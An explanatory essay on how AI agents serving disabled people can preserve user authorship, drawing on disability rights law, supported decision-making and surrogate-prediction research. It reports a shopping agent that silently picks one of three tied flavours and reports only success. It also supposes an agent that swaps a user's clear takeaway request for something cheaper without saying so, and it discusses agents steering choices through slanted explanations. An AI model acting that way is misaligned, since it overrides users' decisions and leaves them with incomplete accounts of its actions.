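# Preserving user authorship when assistive AI agents act for people with disabilities

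## What does it mean to remain the author of an action someone else carries out?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for its user, rather than only giving answers as a plain chatbot does. Disabled people can use agents for things they find slow, painful or impossible to do unaided, such as shopping on a cluttered website, filling in a benefits form, speaking in a meeting or lifting a cup with a robot arm. Like anyone who acts for another person, an agent ends up deciding details that its user never mentioned. Preserving user authorship means leaving the choices that matter with the user while the agent does the work.

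*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from a field study with blind users. A blind shopper tells an agent to put the cheapest sweetened sparkling water in the cart. The agent searches the store's website, sorts the results by price and adds the top one. Three flavours share the lowest price but have different customer ratings, and the agent does not mention the other two. A sighted shopper watching the screen could have noticed them. The agent's report that the water is in the cart is accurate, but it is all the blind shopper learns.

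The agent placed an order, which the shopper wanted, but it also chose a flavour without being asked to and without telling the shopper. The instruction fixed the price and the kind of drink but left the flavour open. A decision point is a step like this, where more than one acceptable option exists and the user's instruction does not settle which to take. A more capable model might have handled the gap better, but it would have reached the same decision point because the gap was in the instruction.

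*Key professional stakeholders roles in promoting older people's autonomy in residential care* defines autonomy as both control over decisions and "autonomy of execution", the power to put one's own choices into effect. A resident who can no longer fasten buttons can still decide what to wear. *Autonomies in Interaction*, which deals with patients who do not follow their treatment, describes autonomy in chronic illness as extending beyond the moment of decision into a process that takes time. Carrying out an errand also takes dozens of small decisions (which shop, which size, delivery or collection), and no instruction covers them all. The line between deciding and carrying out therefore depends on which of the open details matter to the person, and cannot be drawn from the task alone.

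A choice is consequential when, by the user's own standard, its outcome matters to their money, health, relationships, legal position or sense of self. Most people would not consider the flavour of a drink consequential, but someone with a citrus allergy would.

### Four conditions

As a working definition, a user is the author of a choice if they knew there was a choice, understood the options, decided personally or by a rule they had set, and could have stopped or changed the decision. This definition is for judging AI agents and has no legal standing. Some everyday examples show where it works and where it is hard to apply.

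A person can be the author of an action without attending to it as it happens. A tenant who sets up a standing order to pay the rent on the first of each month is still the author of the payment if they are asleep when the money leaves the account, because they chose the amount, payee and date and can cancel the order. Similarly, a shopper who once tells an agent "lemon if they have it, otherwise plain" has settled the flavour of many future bottles. But a rule only covers what its maker foresaw. If the building changes hands, the standing order keeps paying the old landlord, and it would be odd to call that the tenant's choice. "Cheapest" was also a rule, and it couldn't settle which bottle to buy when three tied on price.

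Suppose an airline's booking form has travel insurance ticked by default. One traveller notices the box, checks the price and leaves it ticked. Another traveller's agent fills in the form and skips the box, and the traveller never learns that it was there. Only the traveller who noticed the box is the author of the insurance purchase, but an observer could not tell which one that was, because the two completed forms are identical.

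Understanding is harder to define. Suppose an agent summarizes two phone contracts as "20 a month" and "25 a month" but omits that the cheaper one lasts three years. The customer picks the cheaper one and appears to have made the decision personally, but the incomplete summary undermined the choice. Full understanding cannot be the requirement, because hardly anyone, sighted or not, reads a whole phone contract. A fair standard is probably that the customer should know the differences that would have changed their mind, though an agent may not know in advance which ones those are.

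To remain the author of an action, a user also needs a real chance to stop or change it. Suppose a user approves a message to their sister, hears a mistake as the agent reads the text back, and finds that the message has already been sent. The user did not have that chance, because the approval sent the message before they could check the wording. People can be the authors of irreversible actions, such as posting a letter, but someone posting a letter can hold on to it until the last second.

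In the sparkling-water case, the shopper could have taken the bottle out of the cart, because Peng and colleagues had instructed their agent not to complete orders by itself. But the shopper didn't know about the agent's choice, so being able to reverse it was of little use.

The definition makes sense for consequential choices but not for every click, because an agent that met it for every click would be no help. Someone therefore has the awkward task of working out which choices are consequential.

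### What agents do, and for whom

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software or websites by clicking, typing and reading the screen. In the version that Peng and colleagues studied, a program first reduces the web page's code to a numbered list of buttons, links and text fields. A language model receives the list, a screenshot and the user's command, and picks one action, such as clicking item 14. The program performs the action, and the cycle repeats with the changed page until the model marks the task complete. The program finds the buttons partly through the accessibility labels that web developers write for screen readers, so a badly labelled page may well cause problems for both the agent and the person it is meant to help.

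Agents appeal to blind people mainly because they save time. A screen reader turns the contents of a screen into speech or braille, mostly in sequence, so a page of forty grocery products takes a long time to hear. An agent can do the weekly shop from an instruction of a sentence or two.

Someone with a motor disability may see the page well but be unable to use a mouse. That person can tell an agent to reorder a prescription and easily follow what it does, but may find it hard to stop the agent if that means reaching a key in time. Similar techniques also move physical objects. The United Nations' *Leaving no one behind* (2025), a background note for a conference on the disability convention, describes a wheelchair that people with severe arm impairments steer with facial expressions.

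People who have difficulty speaking use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), the tools and methods that supplement or replace natural speech. With a language model added to an AAC device, a person can select "dentist, Tuesday, no" and the device will speak a full, polite sentence asking to move the appointment. The United Nations note mentions personalised support with daily tasks for people with cognitive disabilities. For example, an agent might go through a housing form one question at a time, in plain words, and enter the person's answers.

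According to the note, there were few statistics or studies by early 2025, and reports from disabled users ranged from positive to very disappointing.

### Why doing it alone is the wrong measure

For a long time, the usual test of an assistive device was whether it let a person do something without help. Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, trace this test to rehabilitation engineering and to a 1988 United States law that defined assistive technology by its effect on "functional capabilities". Early accessibility researchers therefore measured completed tasks, errors and time to independence. By those measures, the sparkling-water order is a success because the drink is in the cart and no sighted person had to help.

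The test also errs in the opposite direction. A person who tells an assistant exactly how to cook dinner scores low, while someone who spends an exhausting evening completing an inaccessible form alone gets full marks. Jang and colleagues cite research in which some wheelchair users preferred to have a carer do a task because using the device took more effort than it was worth. People also seldom act entirely alone, since a power wheelchair, for example, needs paved roads, electricity and somebody to repair it.

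*Rethinking Interdependence in HCI* (Yildiz and Gerling, 2026) cites the disability scholar Solveig Reindal on how professionals and disabled people often define independence differently. Professionals tend to mean washing and dressing oneself, while disabled people tend to mean being in control of one's life and making the decisions in it. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the UN disability convention, agrees with disabled people. In its *General comment No. 5 (2017) on living independently*, it told governments not to interpret independence solely as the ability to carry out daily activities by oneself. The Committee treats independence as freedom of choice and control, including over small matters such as what to eat, when to go to bed, and whether to have a tablecloth and candles on the table. "Such actions and decisions constitute who we are," it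 wrote. On that view, even choosing a flavour of sparkling water may matter.

Being able to do a task unaided is still useful. Participants in the study by Peng and colleagues asked for instructions on doing tasks by hand, to use when the agent failed. A person with another way to get the shopping done also has a kind of control, because they can refuse bad help.

### Personal assistance

Disabled activists developed a model for getting help without losing control decades before anyone could apply it to software. Bennett (2020) recounts in *Toward Centering Access in Professional Design* that activists in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s fought institutions that restricted where residents could go and what they could do, and that they used "independence" to mean the right to choose how to live. The first Centre for Independent Living opened in Berkeley in 1972 and later named personal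 assistance as a core service, according to *A Roadmap on Independent Living* (2026) by the European Network on Independent Living (ENIL). ENIL defines personal assistance as one-to-one support that follows the disabled person's needs, wishes and authority. The assistant does almost anything the person asks, from cooking to helping them stay organised.

General Comment No. 5 describes personal assistance as human support that the disabled person directs. The person controls the funding and decides who provides the help and how, when and where. They also recruit, train and supervise their assistants, and do not have to share them unless they freely agree to. People may choose how much of this to manage themselves and contract out the rest, but any question about the assistance must still go to them. A person can also exercise control through supported decision-making, in which they get help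 to reach and communicate a decision that remains legally theirs. The Committee regards any arrangement in which the person lacks full self-determination as a breach of the convention's standard, whatever the provider calls it.

People who use personal assistance shaped much of the model. *Model National Personal Assistance Policy*, edited by Ratzka (2004), is a draft law that users of such services put together from their experience in eight European countries. There is less evidence on results, and it comes largely through advocates. ENIL cites a survey in which 63% of people with a personal budget, public money for buying their own support, said it had given them more control over their care. But being in charge also takes work, and in other results that ENIL cites, 29% described the allocation of the budget as a bad experience, with stress and long delays.

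The Committee's definition covers human support, so it excludes AI agents, but parts of the support model still apply to them. The duty to direct questions to the disabled person applies directly. When the user's instructions don't settle a decision, the agent should ask the user rather than rely on the store's ranking or a relative's opinion. Recruiting and training carry over poorly, because a company trained the AI model, the same model serves many other people, and the company can replace it without consulting any of them.

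### Interdependence, and where it pulls away

Disability justice activists, many of them queer, trans, Black or Indigenous, came to feel that independence described their lives poorly. According to Bennett, they relied on networks in which they both gave and received help, partly because public programmes had mostly served white disabled people. Bennett, Brady and Branham brought this thinking into technology research in 2018 with *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design*. They meant interdependence to complement independence, and called it "one possible orientation to, not a prescription for" research and design. The frame emphasises relations among people, tools and surroundings, help that runs both ways, and the work disabled people themselves do to create access. It also challenges the ranking of people by ability.

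In the acknowledgements of her own dissertation, Bennett thanks people too numerous to name who formatted documents, made slides look good, assembled tiny hardware parts and analysed video with her, jobs that are slow or impossible for a blind person. She adds that academia rewards disabled people for acting as if they had done everything alone. Nobody would doubt that she is the dissertation's author. A person can remain the author of work that involved a lot of skilled help, and the helpers can be credited too.

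Personal assistance and interdependence differ on who decides what. In personal assistance, the shopper names a bottle and the assistant picks it up. In interdependence, a friend might say that the peach one was horrible last time, and the two of them talk it over before something goes into the cart. The working definition covers the friend's case, because the shopper knew, understood, agreed and could have refused. But it describes only the shopper's part, and an advocate of interdependence would say that it leaves out the friend's contribution.

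*The Care Work of Access* (Bennett, Rosner and Taylor, 2020) gives an example of what an AI guide can miss when it takes a narrow view of the task. The guide warns a blind walker about a passerby on the left and recommends a quicker route, but the passerby is the walker's companion and the two are out for a stroll. The researchers also filmed three pairs of people with different levels of vision and saw well-meant help slip, at times, into treating the disabled partner as a mere recipient. Three pairs are too few to show how often this happens.

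Critics inside the disability movement also worry that warm talk of interdependence can hide compulsion. Everyone relies on other people, but disabled people often have dependence imposed on them, and Yildiz and Gerling report a fear that the word "interdependence" blurs the difference. Of the 70 papers they reviewed, 37 never clearly defined the term, which doesn't help. The activist Stacey Milbern, whom Bennett cites, criticized the romanticizing of interdependence after the California power shutoffs of 2019, when disabled people had to crowdfund generators to keep breathing equipment running. Personal assistance also has a practical weakness, because somebody has to pay for it, and ENIL reports that few countries have nationwide personal budgets.

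Jang and colleagues propose judging both arrangements by whether disabled people have the power to choose between independence and interdependence, or, in their words, "Do they get to decide?" On this account, dependence means living on terms that somebody else imposed, so a person alone with a machine can be dependent. This describes the sparkling-water shopper rather well, who had no human helper and no say in the flavour. The proposal is based on a reading of 90 earlier papers, and nobody has tested it as a design method.

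The disagreement has practical consequences for the design of agents. *Channelling, Coordinating, Collaborating* (2026) objects to the habit of building one tool for one person's limitation, and envisages AI that also coordinates work among people with different abilities and makes bounded contributions of its own. An agent on the personal-assistance pattern would list the three flavours and wait for the shopper to choose. A contributing agent would add that the lemon has the best reviews, which helps someone who cannot see the ratings but also steers the choice. The shopper knows the friend who warns against the peach and can discount that friend's taste, whereas the agent's maker may have an interest in the sale. One answer is to let users set how much advice they get, much as the Committee lets people choose how closely to manage their assistants.

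## What does supported decision-making ask of a supporter?

Anyone who advises on a choice can end up making it, whether they are a friend, a paid assistant or a software maker. Disability law has dealt with this problem longest for people whom others judged unable to decide for themselves. The traditional answer was guardianship, in which a court or other authority transfers a person's power to make some or all decisions to someone else. Guardians have usually followed a best-interests standard, deciding according to what they judge to be good for the person.

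*Legal Capacity and Supported Decision-Making* (Latimier, 2023) cites an estimate that about a million people in Council of Europe countries have lost their legal capacity in this way. National rates range from 32 people under guardianship per 100,000 in Finland to 586 in Hungary. Differences in how well people make decisions can hardly explain that gap. In 2010 and 2011, the European Union's Fundamental Rights Agency did fieldwork with more than 200 people with intellectual disabilities or mental health conditions. Participants described having no part in the proceedings, losing control of their money and not knowing where their guardian's power ended.

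Reformers want to replace guardianship with supported decision-making, which leaves the decision with the person. The main legal basis for the change is Article 12 of the UN disability convention of 2006.

### Article 12, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph of Article 12 gives disabled people the right to recognition as persons before the law, which means they can hold rights and duties. *Article 12 CRPD* (Series and Nilsson, 2018), a chapter of a legal commentary on the convention, quotes the view that a state breaches this paragraph if it refuses to register a disabled child's birth.

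Under the second paragraph, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to make decisions that the law recognises. Governments have mostly withheld the power to decide from disabled people. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, gives the example of laws that let disabled people own property but do not always respect their decisions to buy or sell it. Even buying a bottle of sparkling water is a contract, so an agent that orders one relies on its user's legal capacity.

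Mental ability varies from person to person and from day to day, whereas in the Committee's view everyone has legal capacity simply by being human. Most legal systems have nevertheless made legal capacity depend on mental ability. Some remove legal capacity because of a diagnosis, some because a decision looks bad, and a growing number because the person fails a "functional" test of how they decide. The test in the Mental Capacity Act 2005 of England and Wales, for example, requires a person to be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision.

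The Committee rejects functional tests too. It objects that authorities apply them to disabled people in particular, and that no assessor can accurately judge "the inner-workings of the human mind". Defenders reply that the test is neutral, because someone with a fever or too much drink inside them can fail it as well. Series and Nilsson think that this misses the worry, since drunkenness doesn't lead to years of guardianship or life in an institution. They also point out that a disabled person's choices are more visible. Someone who relies on carers has witnesses to every odd decision, and most people do not. (An agent that logs every order would be one more witness.)

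Paragraph 3 requires governments to give disabled people access to the support they may need to exercise their legal capacity. The Committee interprets support broadly, to include a trusted friend, a sign language interpreter, a bank's plain-language account of a loan, or a plan in which someone sets out what they want for a time when they cannot communicate. A screen reader that lets a blind customer bank online fits this description, as does speech recognition for someone who cannot type. An AI agent that fills in the bank's form would also fit. Support must cost the person little or nothing, and they must be free to refuse it, change it or end it.

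People with purely physical disabilities also need this protection. Series and Nilsson note that prejudice about their competence has kept some physically disabled people in the UK from voting.

Paragraph 4 requires safeguards against abuse. Any measure relating to legal capacity must respect the person's rights, will and preferences ("will and preferences" is the convention's phrase for what a person wants). It must also be free of conflict of interest and undue influence, fit the person's circumstances, last as short a time as possible and be regularly reviewed by an independent authority or court. The Committee treats fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation between supporter and person as signs of undue influence. It adds that protection must leave people the right to take risks and make mistakes. Conflict of interest is easier to spot. A care home owner has one when advising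 a resident on whether to move out, and so does an AI company that earns a commission on what its agent buys.

Under the fifth paragraph, disabled people also have an equal right to own and inherit property, control their own financial affairs, and get loans and mortgages.

### When nobody can learn what the person wants

A supporter needs to know what the person wants, but a person in a coma expresses no wishes, and a person with dementia may express conflicting ones. The Committee says that if significant efforts have failed to establish what someone wants, the "best interpretation of will and preferences" must replace any judgement of their best interests.

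The two standards can give different answers. Suppose a woman can no longer communicate, has limited savings, and owns a boiler and a piano that both need repair. Someone deciding in her best interests would repair the boiler, but someone who remembers that she wore two jumpers all winter and played every evening might repair the piano. The Committee's rule resembles substituted judgment, which means deciding for someone by working out what they would have chosen. Both are difficult because even close relatives often guess wrong. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, argues that readers have confused the best interpretation with the true one, and that the Committee has given little guidance on what "best" means. If so, an agent would not meet the standard just by predicting its user's choices perfectly.

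A person's wishes can also conflict. Series and Nilsson mention someone with severe anorexia who does not want to eat but does want to live. The psychiatrist Szmukler, whose work they discuss, distinguishes a person's will (their deeply held and fairly stable values) from a momentary preference, and would follow the will when the two diverge. The danger is that an outsider then decides which of the person's wishes count, so other writers stay as close as they can to what the person says and does now. AI agents would face everyday versions of this conflict. For example, a user who said in January that they wanted to save money might ask in March for an expensive takeaway. An agent that orders something cheaper without telling them puts its own reading of the user's values above a clear request.

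Lawyers disagree about who has made the decision when a supporter interprets a disabled person's wishes. Francis and Silvers, in a paper that Series and Nilsson cite, compare the supporter to a prosthesis, so that the person decides and the supporter is only the means. Arstein-Kerslake objects that a supporter is not mechanical and leaves traces in the decision. Many lawyers prefer to state openly that the supporter decided, partly because the supporter then owes the person a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty. A language model also leaves traces, from its training and its maker's settings, although the prosthesis comparison looks more natural for software. Software cannot owe anyone loyalty, so that duty would have to fall on the company behind it.

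### The supporter's tasks in Irish law

Ireland's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* sets out the supporter's job in some detail. Most of it took effect in April 2023. The Act is phasing out wardship, a form of guardianship based on the Lunacy Regulation (Ireland) Act of 1871, and it provides three tiers of help. A person who expects trouble with certain decisions can appoint a decision-making assistant, who helps but does not decide. They can instead appoint a co-decision-maker, who decides jointly with them. If neither arrangement is enough, a court can appoint a decision-making representative to decide for them.

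The Act presumes that people have capacity, and nobody may treat them as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help have failed. An unwise decision is not in itself evidence that someone lacks capacity. The Act keeps a functional test of capacity, contrary to the Committee's view, but someone who can communicate a decision through assistive technology counts as able to communicate it, and someone who can follow an explanation in clear language or pictures counts as able to understand. An AI agent could therefore affect whether a person is found to have capacity, even if it holds no official role. For example, a man who cannot follow a tenancy agreement on paper might pass the test because he can follow an agent's explanation and answer through a speech device.

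A decision-making assistant has five tasks. They are easiest to see in a single case, such as that of a woman with an intellectual disability who is thinking of moving to another flat.

The assistant helps her get the information she needs, such as the lease, the rent, the bus routes and the effect on her benefits. An agent could collect much of this quickly. The Act limits assistants to information that the decision reasonably requires and forbids them to use it for any other purpose, which would rule out passing her bank statements to an advertiser.

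The assistant then explains the information, which under the Act includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice and of not deciding. These would make a decent checklist for an AI agent. Language models are good at putting a lease into plain words, and they can repeat the explanation as often as she likes. Repetition helps because a person who retains information only briefly may still have capacity under the Act.

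Finding out what she wants and helping her communicate it is harder. She may agree with whoever spoke last, or she may never have had a choice of home before. Her sister may know that she goes quiet when she dislikes something. The Committee says that a person's way of communicating must not exclude them from support, even if very few people understand it. A model trained on how most people express themselves is likely to do worst for these people. An agent can keep a record of her earlier choices, but the record would reflect what was on offer as well as what she liked.

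Next the assistant helps her make and express the decision, but may not make it for her. It might, for example, draft a letter to the landlord from a few words of hers. The law treats a decision made with this help as her own for all purposes.

Finally, the assistant tries to carry out the decision by giving notice on the old flat, booking a van and changing her address with the bank. Computer-use agents suit this work, but it is also where they are most likely to start deciding for her, because every form requires new decisions, such as whether to buy the removal firm's insurance. The Act offers a partial answer because its definition of a "decision" includes a class of decisions. She could settle many details beforehand with a standing instruction, which covers a class of choices so that the agent need not ask each time.

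An AI agent could do much of this work for the woman or her assistant, but it could not be the assistant, because the Act requires an adult who is answerable. Anyone can complain about an assistant to the Director of the Decision Support Service, the public body that oversees these arrangements, and a court can end the assistant's role. The owner of a care home cannot assist a resident unless the two are close family. Anyone who uses coercion or undue influence to make someone sign an assistance agreement can be imprisoned for up to five years. A user whose AI agent serves them badly can cancel the subscription, but the Act gives them no comparable way to complain about the company.

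### The upper tiers

A co-decision-maker must be an unpaid relative or friend whom the person trusts from personal contact. The agreement needs two witnesses, two character references and a professional's opinion that the person has capacity with this help. Once it is registered, the co-decision-maker must go along with the person's wishes unless serious harm to that person or someone else is reasonably foreseeable. An AI agent would not qualify as a friend, at least as the Act defines one. Letting a company's software withhold agreement to a disabled adult's decision would also be a much bigger step than letting it explain a lease.

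Some people have no friend or relative who can act as their supporter. For *The journey from wardship to supported decision-making*, the National Disability Authority (2026) observed 66 hearings, at which 59 people left wardship. In five cases the court appointed a representative for someone who could have decided with a co-decision-maker, because there was nobody suitable and willing. Somebody will probably suggest AI agents to fill this gap. They might help, but a person with no friends nearby also has nobody to notice if the agent steers them.

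A court can appoint a representative for specified decisions if it finds that the person lacks the capacity to make them even with a co-decision-maker. The representative must try to find out what the person wants, and the court must keep the representative's powers as narrow and as brief as the circumstances allow. An AI agent could compile a file of the person's past choices for the representative to weigh. But if the agent in effect made the decision and the representative merely signed it, that would defeat the purpose of appointing someone answerable.

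So far Ireland has mostly used the top tier. According to the Authority, 250 people had left wardship by the end of November 2025. Of these, 195 (78%) got a representative, 22 (9%) needed a co-decision-maker and 33 (13%) left with no formal support. They are not typical, because courts had already judged all of them incapable under the old law, but registrations among the wider public show a similar pattern. The Irish government's press release *Minister of State Higgins welcomes Independent Report on the Effectiveness* reports over 2,000 representation orders since 2023. The law firm Hayes Solicitors, in *Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015*, counted only 202 assistance agreements and 185 co-decision-making agreements, and suggested limited public awareness as a reason. In 2023 the national broadcaster, RTÉ, reported an estimate that 220,000 people in Ireland may have difficulties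 with capacity. Many of them presumably get help from family without signing anything.

### Should any substitute decision-making remain?

The Committee wants governments to abolish substitute decision-making, and does not accept keeping it alongside support. *General comment No. 1 (2014)* originally defined substitute decision-making regimes by three features: the law removes a person's legal capacity, someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will, and the decision-maker follows the person's objective best interests. In January 2018, the Committee corrected the "and" in that list to "or". *CRPD corrections and updates*, on the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, explains that any one feature is now enough, so the definition covers many more laws. It covers Ireland's representatives because a court can appoint one against the person's will, even though representatives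 must follow the person's wishes as far as practicable.

The convention deliberately leaves open whether guardianship is ever permissible. Series and Nilsson report that a coalition of disability organisations pressed to abolish guardianship, while many governments wanted to keep it for exceptional cases. The chair of the negotiations asked the coalition whether there were no extreme cases. Its representative answered that support could range from zero to 100 per cent. When asked whether 100 per cent support was simply substitute decision-making, the representative said that a need for 100 per cent would become 99, then 98, and so on. The negotiators settled on wording that each side could interpret as supporting its position. Eight countries, including Canada, Australia and Norway, then declared that they understood Article 12 to allow substitute decision-making or guardianship, and Ireland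 entered a similar reservation when it ratified in 2018.

This disagreement is partly about terminology. Both sides accept that someone else must decide for a patient in a coma. The Committee calls this support if nobody imposed the decision-maker against the patient's will and the decision follows the best interpretation of the patient's wishes. Its critics say it is still substitution. The disagreement has practical consequences when a person states a clear wish that others think is disastrous and perhaps based on a misunderstanding.

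Abolitionists argue that guardianship has led to institutions, forced treatment and the loss of ordinary freedoms, and that any exception will expand until it restores the old system. The lawyer and activist Minkowitz, an abolitionist, has said she would prefer death to undergoing forced psychiatry again. Supporters of a last-resort exception answer that some people need protection from exploitation they cannot recognise, and that a life-saving treatment may be the only way to preserve any later choice. Disabled people disagree among themselves. The activist Plumb objects to the kind of intervention psychiatry offers, rather than to all intervention. People with dementia, perhaps the largest group affected in rich countries, seem to have had little part in the negotiations.

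Flynn and Arstein-Kerslake propose a middle course, a rule for everyone, disabled or not, that would permit intervention to prevent imminent and serious harm to the person's own life, health or safety. It would allow someone to stop a person jumping from a high building but would not allow forced feeding. Dhanda, another supporter of universal legal capacity, asks how this differs from the old system. By 2018 no country had abolished substitute decision-making entirely, and the Committee has kept pressing states to do so. In extracts collected by the International Disability Alliance (2025), a network of disability organisations, the Committee criticised Finland for the large number of people under guardianship. Two years earlier, it had criticised a German reform for leaving some forms of substitution in place.

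This dispute matters little for an AI agent, since neither side would let a supporter take over on its own initiative when it thinks the user is making a mistake. Even the governments that insist on a last resort want legal safeguards around it, and Article 12 calls for review by an independent authority or court.

### What the evidence shows, and the worry about steering

There is little research on whether support changes people's decisions or wellbeing. Series and Nilsson summarise two reviews, both of which judged the evidence limited. Kohn and Blumenthal found a lack of evidence on how often people use supported decision-making where it is available, who uses it, who supports them, and what the outcomes are. Davidson and colleagues used a broader definition that included advance plans for a mental health crisis, and found some evidence that users gained decision-making skills, confidence,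 involvement in their community and a sense of control over their lives. In 2018 it was still unknown whether support increases self-determination, and a resource centre in the United States was starting a five-year study of the question.

Pilot projects are encouraging but hard to learn from. One in South Australia found support a workable alternative to guardianship in many cases. A Swedish scheme of "personal ombuds" helped people who were reluctant to deal with ordinary psychiatric and welfare services, and other countries have set up similar schemes. Latimier found too little detail in the published evaluations of four pilots to build a tool for analysing how Article 12 works in practice. Latimier also studied six other projects, partly through interviews, and found some progress but many gaps. People who volunteer for a pilot are also likely to be keen on the idea and to have keen supporters.

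In Ireland, the National Disability Authority's researchers met 27 people who were in wardship or had recently left it. Eleven could not contribute themselves, so the researchers interviewed the person responsible for their affairs. Only five participants had completed the discharge process. Those who had left wardship spoke of freedom and of making their own daily decisions, but also of fear at being responsible for them. The group is too small to estimate an average effect, but these accounts suggest that people who have seldom been allowed to make decisions may need practice as well as rights. As Series and Nilsson point out, guardianship has no better evidence behind it, so the weakness of the research is not a reason to return to guardianship.

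Kohn and Blumenthal thought it too early to rule out that supported decision-making disempowers people by making undue influence easier. In their review, Davidson and colleagues found that the value of support depends heavily on how supporters listen and how they present choices and information. Skill in presenting choices could also allow such influence, because a supporter can present them so that only one sounds sensible. Latimier cites reports that people with disabilities may not get full information about their health or finances because somebody has already selected it for them. This selection may be well meant and need not involve fear or threats, so someone looking for the Committee's signs of undue influence could easily miss it.

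AI agents make this worse in one way, because a slant in how a widely used model explains leases would reach everyone who asked it about one. That slant may also be easier to detect than a relative's. Nobody records what a sister says at the kitchen table, but a tester can give an agent the same two flats many times in different orders and check whether its descriptions favour the flat listed first or the one whose landlord pays the agent's maker. Logs of real conversations would reveal more, but they would also be a detailed record of someone's private decisions, so the user should control who reads them.

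## Is it enough to predict correctly what a person would choose?

If a supporter could predict everything a person would choose, asking the person might seem unnecessary. Courts and hospitals have had to consider this for patients who cannot answer for themselves. They follow one of two standards: what the patient would have chosen (substituted judgment) or what would be good for the patient (best interests).

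*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes how relatives and doctors usually make healthcare decisions for patients who lack the capacity to decide. They first follow any wishes the patient expressed in advance. If there are none, they infer what the patient would want from the patient's values, past decisions and remarks. If they know nothing of the patient's values, or the patient has never been able to decide, they choose what is in the patient's best interests. Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when an important decision is due.

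### The Saikewicz case

In April 1976, doctors in Massachusetts diagnosed Joseph Saikewicz, aged 67, with acute leukaemia. He had a profound intellectual disability, communicated by gestures and grunts, and had lived in state institutions since 1923. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 40 per cent chance of remission, probably lasting 2 to 13 months, but would certainly make him suffer. Without it he would probably die within weeks or months, in little pain. His two sisters preferred not to be involved. A court-appointed guardian recommended against treatment, a judge agreed, and the state's highest court upheld the decision.

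In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, Justice Liacos (1977) wrote that the court's aim was to find out what this particular man wanted and needed, even if most people would think it unwise. Most people with his illness chose chemotherapy, but Liacos gave that little weight because those patients knew why they were in pain and had hope to sustain them. To compare fairly, he wanted to know how many people would agree to treatment if they knew only that somebody would take them to a strange place, perhaps restrain them, and hurt them for a benefit they could not grasp. The court concluded that Saikewicz would have refused.

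The court asked what Saikewicz would have chosen if he were competent, while taking his incompetence into account, though no such person had ever existed. McCarthy and Howard, in *Supported Decision-Making*, see no reason to think that a person's values would stay the same with wholly different mental abilities. The guardian had reached the same answer as the court but had described it as being in Saikewicz's best interests. When there is little evidence about a person, it is hard to distinguish what they would choose from what is in their best interests.

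Substituted judgment can also justify major interventions. Liacos mentions a 1969 Kentucky case in which the court allowed surgeons to remove a kidney from a donor who could not legally consent, because it presumed the donor would have agreed. But the best-interests standard can be worse. McCarthy and Howard criticise a 2007 ruling by a United States appeals court on surgery for people with intellectual disabilities. The court held that such decisions should follow best interests because the true wishes of people who had never had legal capacity could not be known, even though the plaintiffs had stated clear wishes.

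### How well relatives predict

Substituted judgment depends on someone correctly predicting what the patient would choose. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies of how well surrogates, the people who decide for a patient, can do this. Researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in hypothetical situations, such as after months in a coma, and separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

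That figure is less impressive than it looks, because anyone can get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right by tossing a coin, and can do much better by always giving the popular answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, patients and surrogates agreed in 96% of 200 pairs when the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug. The surrogates identified only one of the five who would have refused it. Agreement over all four scenarios was 76.5%, but a statistic that corrects for chance (kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement) ranged from -0.02 to 0.18, so the surrogates mostly knew what people in general want.

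Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, then tested a rule that used no information about the individual patient. The rule, based on American opinion surveys, predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both scores are above 68%, probably because the scenarios to which the rule could be applied were easier to predict.

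Later work has found broadly similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists studies with a median agreement of 71% and a range from 33% to 100%. In one of them, from 1994, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were markedly more accurate, so talking may help after all. But *I Wish I Knew* cites research on couples in which planning ahead did not predict how well people knew their partner's wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that surrogates try to follow their partner's wishes but cannot entirely put their own aside, and that differences in attitudes to risk may explain some of the errors.

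Even an ideal surrogate could not be right every time. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably.

### Machines that predict

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical "patient preference predictor" to improve on these results. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences, and a model would estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would want. Doctors and relatives could use the estimate as an aid to discussion, as a default that a relative could overrule by objecting, or as a stronger default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values could override.

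Critics objected that such a predictor would treat patients as members of a group. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* that would use a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, blog posts and medical records. Doctors could question this "digital psychological twin" about the case in front of them. The model might also give reasons, such as an old email the patient wrote to a man whose father could not communicate after a stroke. In that email, the patient said he would never want to be kept alive in that state. The patient's family could then judge whether he had meant it.

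Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) reported the first test of a machine learning predictor in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used the kind of data found in medical records, and a third added information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6% accurate. This is only slightly above the pooled accuracy of human surrogates, and the test covered a single question.

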